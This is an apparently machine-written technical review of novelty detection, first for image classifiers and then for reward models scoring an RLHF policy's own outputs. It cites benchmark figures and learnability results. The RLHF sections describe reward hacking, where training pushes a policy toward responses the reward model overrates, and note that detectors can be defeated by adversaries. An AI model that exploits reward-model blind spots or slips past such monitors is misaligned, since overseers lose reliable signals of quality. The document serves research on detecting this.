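# Novelty detection on a classifier's inputs and on a generative policy's own outputs

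## The two settings and the terms they need

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of deciding whether a data point is unlike a reference set. It matters because a trained model returns an output for any input, even one unlike everything in its training data, and the output often doesn't indicate a problem. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis when it should flag the case for a human. Researchers built most detectors for classifiers like this one, whose inputs come from outside the model. More recently, they have applied detectors to text that a language model writes during its own training and a second model scores.

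*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "OOD detection" from "novelty detection" by reserving the first term for systems that must also sort familiar items into their classes. A model that scores text has no classes to sort items into, so the two terms can serve as synonyms here.

### A photo classifier and a language model

Yang and colleagues use the example of a food classifier that receives photographs from users. Suppose its developer trains a network on pictures of ten dishes to output a probability for each dish. If a user uploads a selfie, the network still has to give the ten dishes probabilities that add up to one, and it may put nearly all of the probability on ramen. A detector placed beside the classifier flags the selfie, and the service rejects it or passes it to a person. The user chose the picture, and neither the classifier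 nor the detector had any part in making it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, starts from the same observation that people who deploy a network usually have very little control over the data it will receive.

The second system is a language model that answers prompts, such as a request to explain why the sky is blue. A reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons of answers, gives each answer a number. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers with high numbers more probable, draws new answers from the adjusted model, and repeats. The reward model can receive an answer unlike any in its training data, just as the food classifier can receive a selfie, and it will still output a number. Here, though, the training process itself produced the unfamiliar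 item. If the number is too high, the next adjustment makes similar answers more common.

In this setting, researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs. Formally, the policy is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

### Novelty score, threshold and AUROC

A detector gives each item a novelty score and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat a low value of the classifier's largest class probability as a sign of novelty, so one minus this probability can serve as the score, with almost no extra computation. A picture that the classifier labels ramen with probability 0.97 scores 0.03, and a picture whose most probable dish reaches only 0.30 scores 0.70. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal representation of an item lies from those of reference items, or how badly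 a small auxiliary network, fitted to the reference items, predicts that representation.

Lowering the threshold catches more selfies but also flags more ordinary pictures of food. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* follows a common convention of setting the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images and then reporting the fraction of novel images that are also accepted.

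To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, most papers report the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area under it equals the chance that a random novel item receives a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

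$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{novel}}) > s(x_{\text{familiar}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x_{\text{novel}}) = s(x_{\text{familiar}})\big)$$

Suppose a detector gives three familiar pictures scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two novel ones scores of 0.3 and 0.6. The novel picture has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one novel and one familiar picture, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

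An AUROC is always measured on a particular pair of datasets. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a typical pair, with CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) as the familiar data and MNIST (handwritten digits) as the novel data, and notes that the two differ greatly. A high AUROC on such a pair does not guarantee a high AUROC on a pair that differs less.

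The AUROC also does not depend on how common novel items are, as *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of novel items and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If half of all items are novel, about 95% of the flags are correct. If one item in a hundred is novel, only about 15% are, yet the AUROC is the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore add a second measure that takes the proportions into account.

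They also distinguish two easily confused problems, predicting whether a model is wrong about an item and predicting whether the item comes from a different distribution. A classifier may correctly name an odd photograph of ramen, and a reward model may correctly score a strange answer. A high AUROC for novelty is therefore only indirect evidence that the detector finds errors.

### How RLHF trains a policy

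The second system is usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three stages, while the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into four, because it treats the collection of human comparisons as a separate stage. The four-stage division is more useful here because each stage produces data that could later serve as a detector's reference.

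In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on example responses, often written by people. The result is the SFT model, $\pi_{\text{sft}}$.

Next they collect preference pairs. The SFT model generates two responses to each prompt, and a human marks the better one. This gives a dataset of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Human labels are expensive, so many experiments replace the human with a gold reward model, a larger reward model whose outputs the researchers treat as the truth.

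In the third stage developers fit the reward model $R(x, y)$ to these pairs. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x, y_l) - R(x, y_w)\big)}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts $R$ to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ over the dataset. Only differences between two responses to the same prompt enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The dataset constrains the scores only where it contains responses, and elsewhere the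 network extrapolates.

Policy training is the last stage. The policy starts as a copy of $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, writes responses to a stream of prompts, and receives a score from the reward model for each. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. A penalty holds the policy near a frozen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model as well, and the full objective is

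$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose only two responses exist, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence from the policy to the reference is then $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. The order matters, because the divergence from the reference to the policy is about 0.51 nats. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible,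 and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual substitute, in which the trainer computes the log-ratio token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) on the responses that the policy wrote.

The reference model in this formula is easy to confuse with a detector's reference distribution. The reference model is what the penalty keeps the policy close to, while the reference distribution is the data the detector measures novelty against. The two coincide only if someone chooses SFT samples as the detector's reference data.

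The KL penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes how training can push a policy into regions far from the reward model's data, where scores are high but the responses are no better. When the score rises while true quality falls, this is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it ignores where the reward model is accurate. The same KL divergence can come from many small changes among well-understood responses or from a single odd phrase that never appeared in the human comparisons.

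A novelty detector is meant to supply the missing information about location. The idea predates current chatbots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested using out-of-distribution detection so that an agent can defer to a human operator when it reaches states the reward model does not cover.

### Training data, validated data and reference data

Any claim that a response is "out of distribution" for a reward model involves three sets of data. The training data are the comparisons developers fitted the model to. The validated distribution is the data on which someone has checked the model's agreement with human judgement, usually measured as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. The reference distribution is the data a detector compares responses against.

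The training distribution, the validated distribution and the reference can all differ. Suppose a company fits a reward model to comparisons of chat replies and of computer programs, checks it against fresh human judgements on chat replies only, and builds a detector from its SFT model's answers to medical questions. A Python script is then inside the training distribution but outside the validated distribution and the reference. The detector flags the script but passes a routine medical answer, even though the company may never have checked the reward model on medicine.

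Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a held-out part of the preference dataset, so the training and validation data share a distribution but no items. Validation can also cover more than the training distribution. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, fit reward models to one preference dataset and measure their accuracy on its held-out part and on five other datasets. A safety argument depends on the validated distribution, because no one knows how often the reward model agrees with people outside that distribution. A detector whose reference is wider than the validated distribution passes responses of kinds on which the reward model was never checked, while one with a narrower reference flags responses of kinds on which the reward model's accuracy is known.

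Nobody has a complete description of any of these distributions, so researchers choose samples to stand in for them. There are three usual candidates.

The preference data are closest to what the reward model learned from. Dai and colleagues estimate which tokens can follow each beginning in that dataset and treat a response as unfamiliar if it contains a token the estimate rules out.

Samples from the SFT model are easier to obtain, because they need no human labels and anyone with the model can draw more. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure how far a response lies from the distribution of SFT responses in the reward model's internal representation. They flag the response if a distance that large would be rare among SFT responses (with a probability below 1%, for example), and track the flagged share during training.

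The third candidate is the outputs of earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. Developers get these outputs when they run the pipeline more than once, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the normal case in production. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies this repeated form, in which each round's policy generates the preference pairs used to train the next round's reward model.

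The candidates can overlap. If the SFT model wrote both responses in every preference pair, as in the first round of Wolf and colleagues, the preference data and SFT samples come from the same distribution and differ only in the human labels and the number of samples. If the pairs come from a public dataset of responses by many models, SFT samples may cover only a small part of that dataset, or none of it.

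A photograph is a single input, but a reward model receives a prompt and a response, and either can be novel. Lin and colleagues call these cases prompt shift and response shift. Prompt shift occurs when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts scores summaries of newspaper articles. Response shift occurs when the prompts stay the same but a different model answers them. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) varies prompts, responses, or both. Training a policy on a fixed set of prompts causes only response shift. The combination can also be novel when the prompt and response are each ordinary. A recipe for onion soup is an ordinary answer to a question about cooking but a strange answer to a question about tax law, and a detector that examines only responses would miss the mismatch.

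### Five assumptions of standard detection

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set out the textbook problem in a few lines. There is a familiar distribution $D_{\text{in}}$, from which the learner draws independent samples, and a novel distribution $D_{\text{out}}$, which the learner does not observe in training. Test points come from the mixture

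$$D_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{out}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that a test point is novel. The detector has to sort test points by origin, and the system then declines to answer on the ones it flags. Five assumptions lie in this set-up and its customary use. The food classifier meets them fairly well, though users who probe the filter to get a picture past it would already break the second.

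1. The reference is fixed and known. For a policy's outputs, preference data, SFT samples and checkpoint outputs all have a claim to the role, and they can give different verdicts on the same response. When developers repeat the pipeline, each round of new comparisons also moves the distribution on which the reward model was fitted and checked.

2. Test points do not depend on the model or the detector. A policy writes its own test points, and every update against the reward model changes the next batch (statisticians speak of feedback covariate shift when a model fitted to earlier data changes the inputs in this way and the rule linking inputs to labels stays fixed). If developers also subtract the novelty score from the reward, training favours whatever the detector passes, including what it passes by mistake.

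3. Test points are not selected for a high score. Policy training makes responses with high reward scores more probable, and best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, selects for the score even if the policy never changes. As Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue, such selection picks out atypical responses whose high scores rest on accidental correlations in the reward model.

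4. Novelty is a reason to reject. The purpose of policy training is to find responses better than those of the SFT model, so some of the novel ones are the improvement that developers want. A flag can also be a reason to ask for a label, and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) accordingly sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger and more expensive model.

5. The share of novel items does not depend on training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that during reinforcement learning the policy gradually produces responses that differ from the reward model's training data, so $\alpha$ can rise as training goes on. A threshold chosen for the proportions at the start may then let through far more novel responses than its developers planned for, while the AUROC gives no hint of the change.

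## An image classifier screening pictures from outside

The food classifier paired with a detector is the standard case of novelty detection. Two common detectors are maximum softmax probability, which uses the classifier's output, and Mahalanobis distance, which uses its internal representation.

### Maximum softmax probability

For each picture, the last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

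$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline uses one minus the largest of these probabilities as the novelty score. Suppose the food classifier's only classes are ramen, pizza and salad. A picture with logits of 5, 1 and 0 has a largest probability of about 0.98, so its novelty score is 0.02. A picture with logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 has a largest probability of about 0.40, so its novelty score is 0.60.

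The method needs no further training and no stored data, but it discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of −5, −9 and −10 also give 0.98, even though all three are low. Later detectors keep this information by scoring the largest logit or the logarithm of the sum in the denominator (the energy score). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still describes the 2016 baseline as highly competitive.

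### Mahalanobis distance

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the second detector in 2018. It works one layer earlier, on the picture's feature vector $e(x)$, which is the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits. In common image networks, this vector has a few hundred to a few thousand entries. The detector works in four steps.

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record their feature vectors.
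2. Average the vectors of each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
3. Subtract the class mean from each vector and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the remainders. The matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
4. For a new picture, compute the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

$$s(x) = \min_{c}\; \big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

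The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar pictures vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 and the class mean is at the origin, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but the first scores 4/4 = 1 and the second scores 4/0.25 = 16. If the features of each class followed a normal distribution exactly, a picture's score relative to its own class mean would follow a chi-squared distribution, and a developer could use that distribution to set a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate.

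Mahalanobis distance can flag a picture that the classifier labels with full confidence if the picture's features are far from every class mean. It also works without classes, because a developer can fit a single mean to all the reference data. The method is therefore easier to apply to a reward model, which has features but outputs one score instead of class probabilities.

### Testing with one familiar and several novel datasets

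Researchers rarely have labelled examples of the unfamiliar pictures that reach a real service, so they build a substitute. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* describes the usual method, which treats one dataset as familiar and several others that share no categories with it as novel.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied this recipe to about 40 methods. For each benchmark, they trained a classifier on the familiar training images, or took one already trained, and scored held-out familiar images and novel ones. They split the novel datasets into near ones, which are hard to tell from the familiar data, and far ones, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include airplane and truck, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. The second benchmark, ImageNet-1K,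 has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images.

The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues for the two detectors above and three later ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the Mahalanobis distance minus the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the training data. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to nearby training pictures in feature space. ASH removes many of the network's late-layer activations before computing a score.

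| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

On the near ImageNet pictures, Mahalanobis distance does little better than guessing. Maximum softmax probability reaches 0.760, so it ranks about one pair in four incorrectly. The comparison's best near result on ImageNet-1K was 0.822, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of the training images. ASH ranks first on ImageNet-1K but last on CIFAR-10, so a developer can't assume that the best detector on one dataset will work well on another.

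Part of the gap between near and far on ImageNet is built into the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues grouped the novel datasets for CIFAR-10 by content, but ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its novel datasets by how well detectors performed on them. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, maximum softmax probability even does slightly worse on the far group (0.778) than on the near one (0.803).

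### Uncertainty and distance as substitutes for origin

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas will not solve the underlying problem. A detector is supposed to determine whether a picture came from a different distribution, but a low softmax probability indicates only that the classifier is uncertain which label applies, and a large Mahalanobis distance indicates only that the picture's features are unusual. A picture from a different distribution can have ordinary features and receive a confident label.

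In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but when they tested it on dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A network can learn to tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes cats from dogs, and if its features don't contain that difference, no formula applied to them can recover it.

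Softmax probabilities fail when a classifier gives a novel picture a high probability or a familiar picture a low one. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence that it had for real trucks. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier rightly spreads its probability across several labels. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with novel pictures, AUROCs fell to around 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models and three novel datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 66.5% of novel ones on average.

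Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from the features themselves by training a linear classifier on feature vectors labeled familiar or novel. Real detectors don't have those labels, so the classifier's performance approximates the best that feature-based methods could do. On a difficult novel dataset, its error was above 5% even with features from the largest model they tested. Ordinary detectors did much worse, largely because most features are irrelevant to the difference between the familiar and novel images. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one novel dataset hurt with others, so a developer has to know what the novel data look like before choosing them.

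An obvious remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as the novel examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as novel, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

Even a perfect model of the familiar distribution may not give the best novelty detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar points follow a one-dimensional bell curve centred on 0 and novel points follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the exact familiar curve flags points far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its centre moved far to the left, gives higher novelty scores to points further right and has an AUROC of about 0.92. The best score is the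 ratio of the two densities, $p(x \mid \text{novel})/p(x \mid \text{familiar})$, and familiar data determine only its denominator.

The benchmark results count against the strongest reading of this argument, since an AUROC of 0.957 on far pictures is useful even if the score measures the wrong thing. Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, adds in the preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable* that some poor results come from faulty tests. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, when memos were the novel class. But the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference set contained them, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911 and plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937.

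This complements Li and colleagues' work more than it refutes it. Over 19 settings without the fault, a classifier trained on labelled examples of novelty reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and Balachandran found that no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The remaining disagreement is largely about what kinds of novelty a detector should have to catch. A detector may do well on a limited and fairly predictable range, even though none can catch every possible kind.

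### When detection is possible at all

Fang and colleagues use learning theory to make this dependence on the range of novel data precise. In their setup, the learner trains only on familiar data and must do well on every pair of familiar and novel distributions in some collection. They call detection learnable if the learner's error approaches the best achievable error as the sample grows.

If the collection contains all possible pairs, detection is not learnable, because in some pairs both distributions can produce the same picture, and a sample of familiar data does not reveal where they overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find cases where detection is learnable, including when the new images differ clearly from the familiar ones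 in both content and style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting.

Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition from uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every pair in the collection, to non-uniform learnability, where the necessary sample size can depend on the pair. They find that even under this weaker requirement, the absence of overlap does not guarantee that detection is possible, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of familiar points leaves gaps, and a novel distribution could lie in them, arbitrarily close to the familiar points.

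Three further conditions make detection possible.

- **A minimum distance.** If every novel point is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every point that the familiar distribution can produce, the learner can accept a new point exactly when it lies within $\tau$ of a reference point. No novel point gets through, and with more data the accepted region grows to cover the familiar distribution. If that distribution also fits in a region of bounded size, one sample size works for all pairs.
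- **Smooth densities.** If there is no overlap and either the familiar or the novel distributions have densities that change gradually, with a known bound on how fast, detection is again learnable. A bound on the size of the familiar region again makes it uniformly learnable.
- **A convex region.** If the familiar distribution has a density and fills a region without dents or holes, and the novel distribution lies outside it, detection is learnable in the non-uniform sense only.

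The minimum-distance result explains why nearest-neighbour methods can work and why Mahalanobis distance failed to detect the dogs. The gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and the network had mapped dogs and cats to the same place in that space, even though their pictures differ. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties of this kind.

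A language model's outputs lack the most basic of these properties. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless sampling cuts off improbable tokens, the SFT model and the trained policy can produce the same responses and differ only in how often they produce each one. Suppose only two responses exist, and training moves their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. Even a detector that knows both distributions can't exceed an AUROC of 0.70 at telling the policy's responses from the SFT model's.

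The photo service doesn't know the density ratio that Li and colleagues describe as the right target for users' pictures, but the trainer can get it for a policy. There the ratio is $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)$, and the trainer already computes its logarithm for the KL penalty. The ratio identifies the responses that training has made more common, but it doesn't show whether the reward model scores them correctly.

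### How well the image setting fits the five assumptions

The image benchmarks satisfy the assumption of a fixed and known reference almost by design. One dataset supplies the classifier's training images, the held-out images used to measure its accuracy, and the detector's reference data. The training, validated and reference distributions are therefore the same, which is rare for reward models. Large-scale pretraining makes the reference less clear. Li and colleagues found that detection on one novel dataset improved sharply for models pretrained on data that included ImageNet-21K, the source of that dataset's pictures. These pictures counted as novel in the test, although the networks may already have been trained on them.

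The assumption that inputs are independent of the model holds less well outside the benchmarks, where people may have reason to deceive the classifier. Spammers reword their messages when a filter starts to block them, and fraudsters change their transactions to avoid the rules that catch them. These inputs depend on the classifier because senders choose the ones that get through. Image detectors are vulnerable in the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2023 showing that attackers can easily defeat existing detectors, and that adding a detector gives attackers another component to target.

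Whether a novel picture should be rejected depends on what is novel about it. The service loses nothing by refusing a selfie, because none of its ten dish labels is correct, but a blurred photograph of ramen still has a correct label. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on such pictures by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the familiar classes to the ImageNet-1K test and counting them as familiar. For near novelty, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other detectors lost more than ten percentage points. The classifier still labelled 54% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, so a detector that rejects unusual-looking pictures also discards correct answers.

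A policy can also receive inputs from the world, so simply contrasting classifiers with policies isn't enough. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) studied a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. At each step the policy receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses one of four engine actions. The next state depends on both the simulator's physics and the chosen action, so the policy partly determines its own future inputs.

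They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and then introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. They could add some faults, such as sensor noise, to a recording afterwards. They had to introduce others, such as a stuck engine control, during the flight, because the fault changes where the craft goes and therefore all the policy's later inputs. The best detector for sensor noise reached an AUROC of 0.999. When the fault altered the craft's motion only after one particular engine action, the best detector reached 0.636. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649 over the nine faults. The highest average, 0.874, came from a detector that predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and measures the error.

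Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and normal flights at the same time steps because a detector's scores can drift even during a normal flight. Comparing early normal steps with late faulty ones can make that drift look like successful detection. With time steps matched, one detector that had looked strong fell to 0.539. The same precaution matters for any data that a policy generates over time.

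The lander is a middle case between data that arrives from outside and data that the model produces. Its policy influences its inputs, but that policy stayed fixed throughout the tests, and the researchers chose the faults without trying to produce a high score. In RLHF, the response being tested is the policy's own output, and training changes the policy in whatever direction raises the reward model's score.

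### The share of novel items

The last assumption is that training does not affect how common novel items are. A photo service meets it reasonably well. The share of selfies may jump after a popular post about the service, but retraining the classifier does not cause the jump.

If $\alpha$ is the share of novel items, $d$ the fraction of them that the detector catches and $f$ the fraction of familiar items that it flags by mistake, the probability that a flag is correct is

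$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\alpha d}{\alpha d + (1-\alpha) f}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example, with $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, and adds the share of novel items among those the detector lets through.

| Share of novel items | Flags per 10,000 items | Flags that are correct | Novel items among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 585 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 67% | 1.2% |
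| 50% | 4,750 | 95% | 9.5% |

A photo service can sample its uploads, estimate what share are novel, and set a threshold that works for some time. In policy training, that share can change from one step to the next. At the start, the policy is still a copy of the SFT model, so nearly all flags are false alarms if SFT samples are the reference. A developer who checks them by hand may decide to raise the threshold. If novel responses later make up half of each batch, even the original threshold would miss fifty times as many of them as it would at a share of 1%, and the next update would train the policy on their scores.

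That calculation also assumes the detector keeps catching 90% of novel items. This is plausible for a photo service as long as users keep sending the same kinds of strange pictures. But a policy in training starts producing new kinds of responses, so a catch rate measured on an early checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

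## Language and reward models tested on fixed text

A news summarizer that has finished training is an intermediate case between the photo service and RLHF. As in RLHF, the model writes the text that the detector examines, but its weights no longer change and no reward model influences what it writes next. Researchers can so collect its outputs, decide which count as novel, and compute an AUROC as they would for photographs.

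### Scoring the input and the output

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapted Mahalanobis distance to models that write one text in response to another. For summarization, they fine-tuned the language model PEGASUS on BBC news articles paired with one-sentence summaries. For translation, they trained a model on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a dataset from a 2015 translation workshop.

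The obvious novelty score for such models is perplexity, the counterpart of maximum softmax probability. It depends on the probability that the model gives each of the $T$ tokens in its own output:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big)$$

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every probability is 0.1. Ren and colleagues found that it detects novelty poorly. It separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.424, where chance is 0.5, so the summarizer was more often confident about the unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles. For some CNN articles, its entire summary was "All images are copyrighted." The model can give a stock sentence like this a very high probability even when it has nothing to do with the article.

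Ren and colleagues' own detector uses the internal vectors of PEGASUS, whose encoder reads the article and whose decoder writes the summary. The detector averages the encoder's final-layer vectors over the article's tokens to get an input embedding, and the decoder's over the summary's tokens to get an output embedding. They fitted one normal distribution to the input embeddings of 10,000 BBC training articles and another to the output embeddings of the articles' human-written summaries. An article's novelty is the Mahalanobis distance of its embedding from the first distribution, and a summary's novelty is the distance of its embedding from the second.

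A large distance can also mean that a text would be unusual anywhere. Ren and colleagues therefore use relative Mahalanobis distance, with the background distribution fitted to a broad sample of text instead of to the training data:

$$s(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z;\, \mu, \Sigma) - \mathrm{MD}(z;\, \mu_0, \Sigma_0)$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the training data, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe the background. For example, an odd BBC article with a distance of 900 from the training data and 1,000 from the background gets a score of −100, while a forum post with distances of 900 and 700 gets a score of 200. The background for summarization was C4, a large collection of web pages, and for translation it was ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs from the web.

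For the output score, Ren and colleagues used the model's own summaries of C4 pages as the background, so they didn't need human-written summaries of those pages. The background therefore also includes the model's typical failures on unfamiliar text, such as repetition, which contrast with the human-written summaries in the training data. As an alternative, they trained a classifier to separate training embeddings from background embeddings and used its logit as the novelty score.

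The table gives their AUROCs for separating BBC articles from four other sources.

| Novelty score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 news publishers) | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
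| Output, relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output, classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Subtracting the background helps most on other publishers' news, which differs least from the BBC's. The output scores do better than the input scores there, possibly because a bad summary looks very different from a human-written one. In translation, the input scores are usually slightly better.

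Every detector seemed to fail on one translation dataset, a set of legal texts that counted as novel because they came from a different collection. Relative Mahalanobis distance on the input had an AUROC of only 0.389. But the legal texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them better than its own held-out sentences (0.781 against 0.674 on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure from 0 to 1). The label "novel" is therefore questionable, as it was for Balachandran's memos, and accepting the texts did no harm.

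These early results came from models with a separate encoder and decoder, while most current chatbots have only a decoder. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) builds a novelty score from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The score identified novel inputs better than entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's token probabilities are) and at least as well as Mahalanobis distance. Its advantage was clearest on less obvious cases.

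### Deciding which outputs to show

A system that refuses every unfamiliar article also refuses some it could have summarized well. Ren and colleagues therefore studied selective generation, in which the system estimates the quality of each output and withholds those likely to be bad.

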